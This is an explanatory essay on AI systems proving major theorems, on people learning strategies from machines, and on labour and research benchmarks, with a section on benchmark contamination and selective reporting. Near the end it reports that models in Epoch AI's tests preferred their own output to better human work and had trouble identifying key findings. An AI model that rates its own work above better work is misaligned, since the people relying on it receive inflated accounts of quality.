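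The problem comes down to comparing two calculations on a square matrix. The permanent is the sum of all products formed by taking one number from each row and each column. For the matrix with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, it is *ad* + *bc*. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and a 1 means a worker can do a job, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different suitable job. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them, so for the two-row matrix above it is *ad* − *bc*.

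The determinant and the permanent of a 20-by-20 matrix are each a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that finds it in a few thousand steps, while the best known methods for the permanent take a number of steps that grows roughly like 2ⁿ for an n-by-n matrix. Calculations with the same number of terms can differ enormously in difficulty, which is another reason why counting possibilities doesn't establish that a problem is intractable.

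Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Anthropic's proof shows that any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes it must have at least

2^(*c* × (log *n*)^(4/3)) = *n*^(*c* × (log *n*)^(1/3))

steps, where *c* is a positive constant and the logarithm is to base 2, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. The exponent on the right keeps growing, so the number of steps eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. But it grows slowly. If *c* were 1, the bound would not pass *n*³ until *n* reached 2²⁷, or about 134 million. For more than forty years, nobody had proved a bound for the permanent that grew faster than *n*² log *n*, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

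Aaronson (2026) points out in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI's first proof has a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) cites a later result that raises the exponent almost to 2.

Lowengrub, who had worked on the problem as a graduate student, explains one way to prove the theorem. The proof starts with a polynomial constructed from a network of points joined by lines. If every way of splitting the network into two parts of similar size cuts many lines, as in a square grid, no small circuit can compute the polynomial. Proving this took new techniques that connect the complexity of tensors (arrays of numbers with more than two dimensions) to ordinary geometry. OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication uses the same framework.

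People did much less here than in the Riemann proof. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated it into about 73,000 lines of Lean, while researchers helped with the presentation. Marcus's objection about expert guidance therefore has little force against this result. Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, said the result went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

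The two companies' proofs share some ideas but differ at important points. As with calculus and the telephone, earlier work may have prepared the way for both.

This theorem, like those about NP-hard problems, limits people as much as machines. It leaves P versus NP open, as Quanta Magazine reported in December in *Dual proofs of the longstanding "VP versus VNP" conjecture* (2026).

### Agents that share their findings

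OpenAI has described how its models solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. The proof, from September 2026, shows that a fluid pushed by an outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises the company's account. In the successful group, about 10,000 copies of a model worked at once and reached a proposed solution in 88 hours. Writing and checking the Lean proof took another 17 hours.

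That is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for a single copy. The agents worked on different versions of the problem. When some of them solved a related problem about frictionless fluids, OpenAI fed the result back into the search. Another system combined what separate groups had learned. The agents divided the work and shared what they found, as Bryson describes people doing when they search.

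It is less clear what ideas the agents started from. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, publicly questioned whether their private sessions with an OpenAI product had informed the company's work. If those sessions did, some of the ideas came from people who had not yet published them. The proof would still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence that the agents had found the approach themselves.

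### People who learn from machines

If machines find things that people had not, human culture can inherit from machines, as machines do from human culture. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) tests when this happens. Participants chose ten moves through a network of linked nodes, and each link gained or lost them points. The best strategy was to accept several small losses early to reach links worth 400 points each. The researchers expected participants to miss this strategy because people tend to avoid losses.

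Each population in the experiment had five generations of eight players. Every player after the first generation could see how well five earlier players had scored, then chose one to watch and copy. In 15 populations, all the players were people. In another 15, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs that had learned the game by trial and error, without human examples.

Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, people learned it from the programs every time. Nine of these 15 populations still used it in the last generation, long after the programs were gone. Depending on the generation, between about 30% and 50% of the people in them could describe the strategy in writing, so many understood what they were copying.

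The programs' advantage came partly from more practice, since in five minutes they trained on 1,000 networks while a person tried six. The experimenters had also designed the puzzle so that the strategy existed and people would overlook it. The result is better evidence about how people learn from machines than about machines' ability to make discoveries.

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery lasts in human culture if people rarely find it themselves, can learn it and can see that it works better. Machine discoveries in Go meet these conditions, and people have played better since AlphaGo. Chess grandmasters have also learned concepts from a program after seeing a few examples. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has not given people comparable intuitions, so they use its predictions but cannot make them themselves.

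People cannot learn seventeen million lines of Lean, but mathematicians have begun to shorten and explain the Riemann proof. They had already done this for an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

### Paid work and research

Proving famous theorems is a narrow skill, and general intelligence needs breadth. The Remote Labor Index tests for breadth with real freelance projects, such as designing a building, making an animation or programming a game. People judge whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) reported that the projects took professionals nearly 29 hours on average, and that the best AI agent succeeded at 2.5% of them in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude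 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded at 41.3%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

These freelance projects are closer to ordinary work than proving a theorem is, and no program can grade them, so the rise is evidence that progress isn't confined to problems that can be checked automatically. But Fable 5.2 still failed at more than half of the projects, clients had written the briefs, and good freelance work rarely requires finding anything new.

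*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments, a skill closer to discovery. In eight open-ended problems from AI research, a model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each problem for comparison. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those attempts, measured by the computing power needed to make the same progress. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

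A searcher who can run only a few tests has to guess well which ones will be informative, so this is direct evidence of better guidance. But it comes from a field where experiments run on computers and produce measurable results, while a chemist or an economist often has to wait longer for less certain results.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports a much less favourable result. Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. Fable 5.2 scored 82% against that standard on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are almost level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They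 also preferred their own output to better work by people.

These findings are based on one organisation's tasks and its own standards for good work, but they fit premise 4 better than the mathematical results do. The same generation of models can produce both a new proof and an unoriginal report. One difference is that a model gets an error message when a proof fails, but no similar signal when a report that looks finished is mediocre.

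### What contamination can explain

Landgrebe and Smith argue that high scores are poor evidence of general ability because the answers may have been in the models' training data. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026 after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Models scored about 23% on a newer set that used private code, compared with over 70% on the old one, though Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge the new problems were also harder.

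OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which would make a model's score too low, yet Landgrebe and Smith treat the finding as another reason to distrust high scores.

Selective reporting can also distort a score. Some companies privately tried many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith connect such cases with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

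This objection applies with some force to the Remote Labor Index. Its creators keep most of the projects private, so models are unlikely to have memorised them, but developers can train on similar work and choose which results to announce. Such training can produce real skill, but higher scores on one set of projects may overstate the improvement in other jobs. TasteVal could have a similar problem if later models learned from published research on the same questions. Contamination can't explain Epoch AI's negative result, because it would have raised the models' scores.

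The objection can't explain the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of VP ≠ VNP, because nobody had a proof of either for a model to memorise. A proof checker accepts only valid steps, however persuasive the invalid ones may sound. Borrowed ideas, as in the dispute over Navier–Stokes, would affect who deserves credit but not whether the theorem is true.

Selective reporting is harder to rule out. In October 2026 OpenAI released 706 mathematical results at once, but a list of successes doesn't show how often the attempts failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that the Riemann hypothesis is less open to this doubt because people had named it in advance as a test of advanced AI. With earlier results, people could suspect that AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

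Landgrebe and Smith could accept all the proofs, because their thesis is about complex systems, such as a conversation or a society. The proofs refute the idea that machines can only repeat what people have found. They are much weaker evidence about whether machines can handle open-ended situations in which no rules define success.

### Problems without a reliable check

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Williams considers the opposite possibility, that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

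Without a reliable check, there is no sure way to tell which of a model's attempts worked, either in training or during a search. But skills learned in other fields may still help. For example, a model that has learned to look for counterexamples in mathematics can also look for them in a legal argument.

Some problems have parts that a machine can check. Software can test whether a bridge design will bear a load, even if people disagree about whether the bridge is beautiful or should be built. A model can search widely for solutions to the parts that can be checked, provided that someone decides how much the other parts matter.

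People can judge work that software can't, as they do for the Remote Labor Index, but they are slow. If assessing one attempt takes an hour, assessing a million takes about 500 years of full-time work. A search that depends on human judges can therefore examine only a few candidates and needs much better guidance than one that uses Lean.

Models could also judge their own attempts, which would be fast and cheap, but this works only if they recognise good work more reliably than they produce it. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work. That finding matters more here than the models' average scores, because a model that can't tell which of two answers is better may find the right one and discard it.
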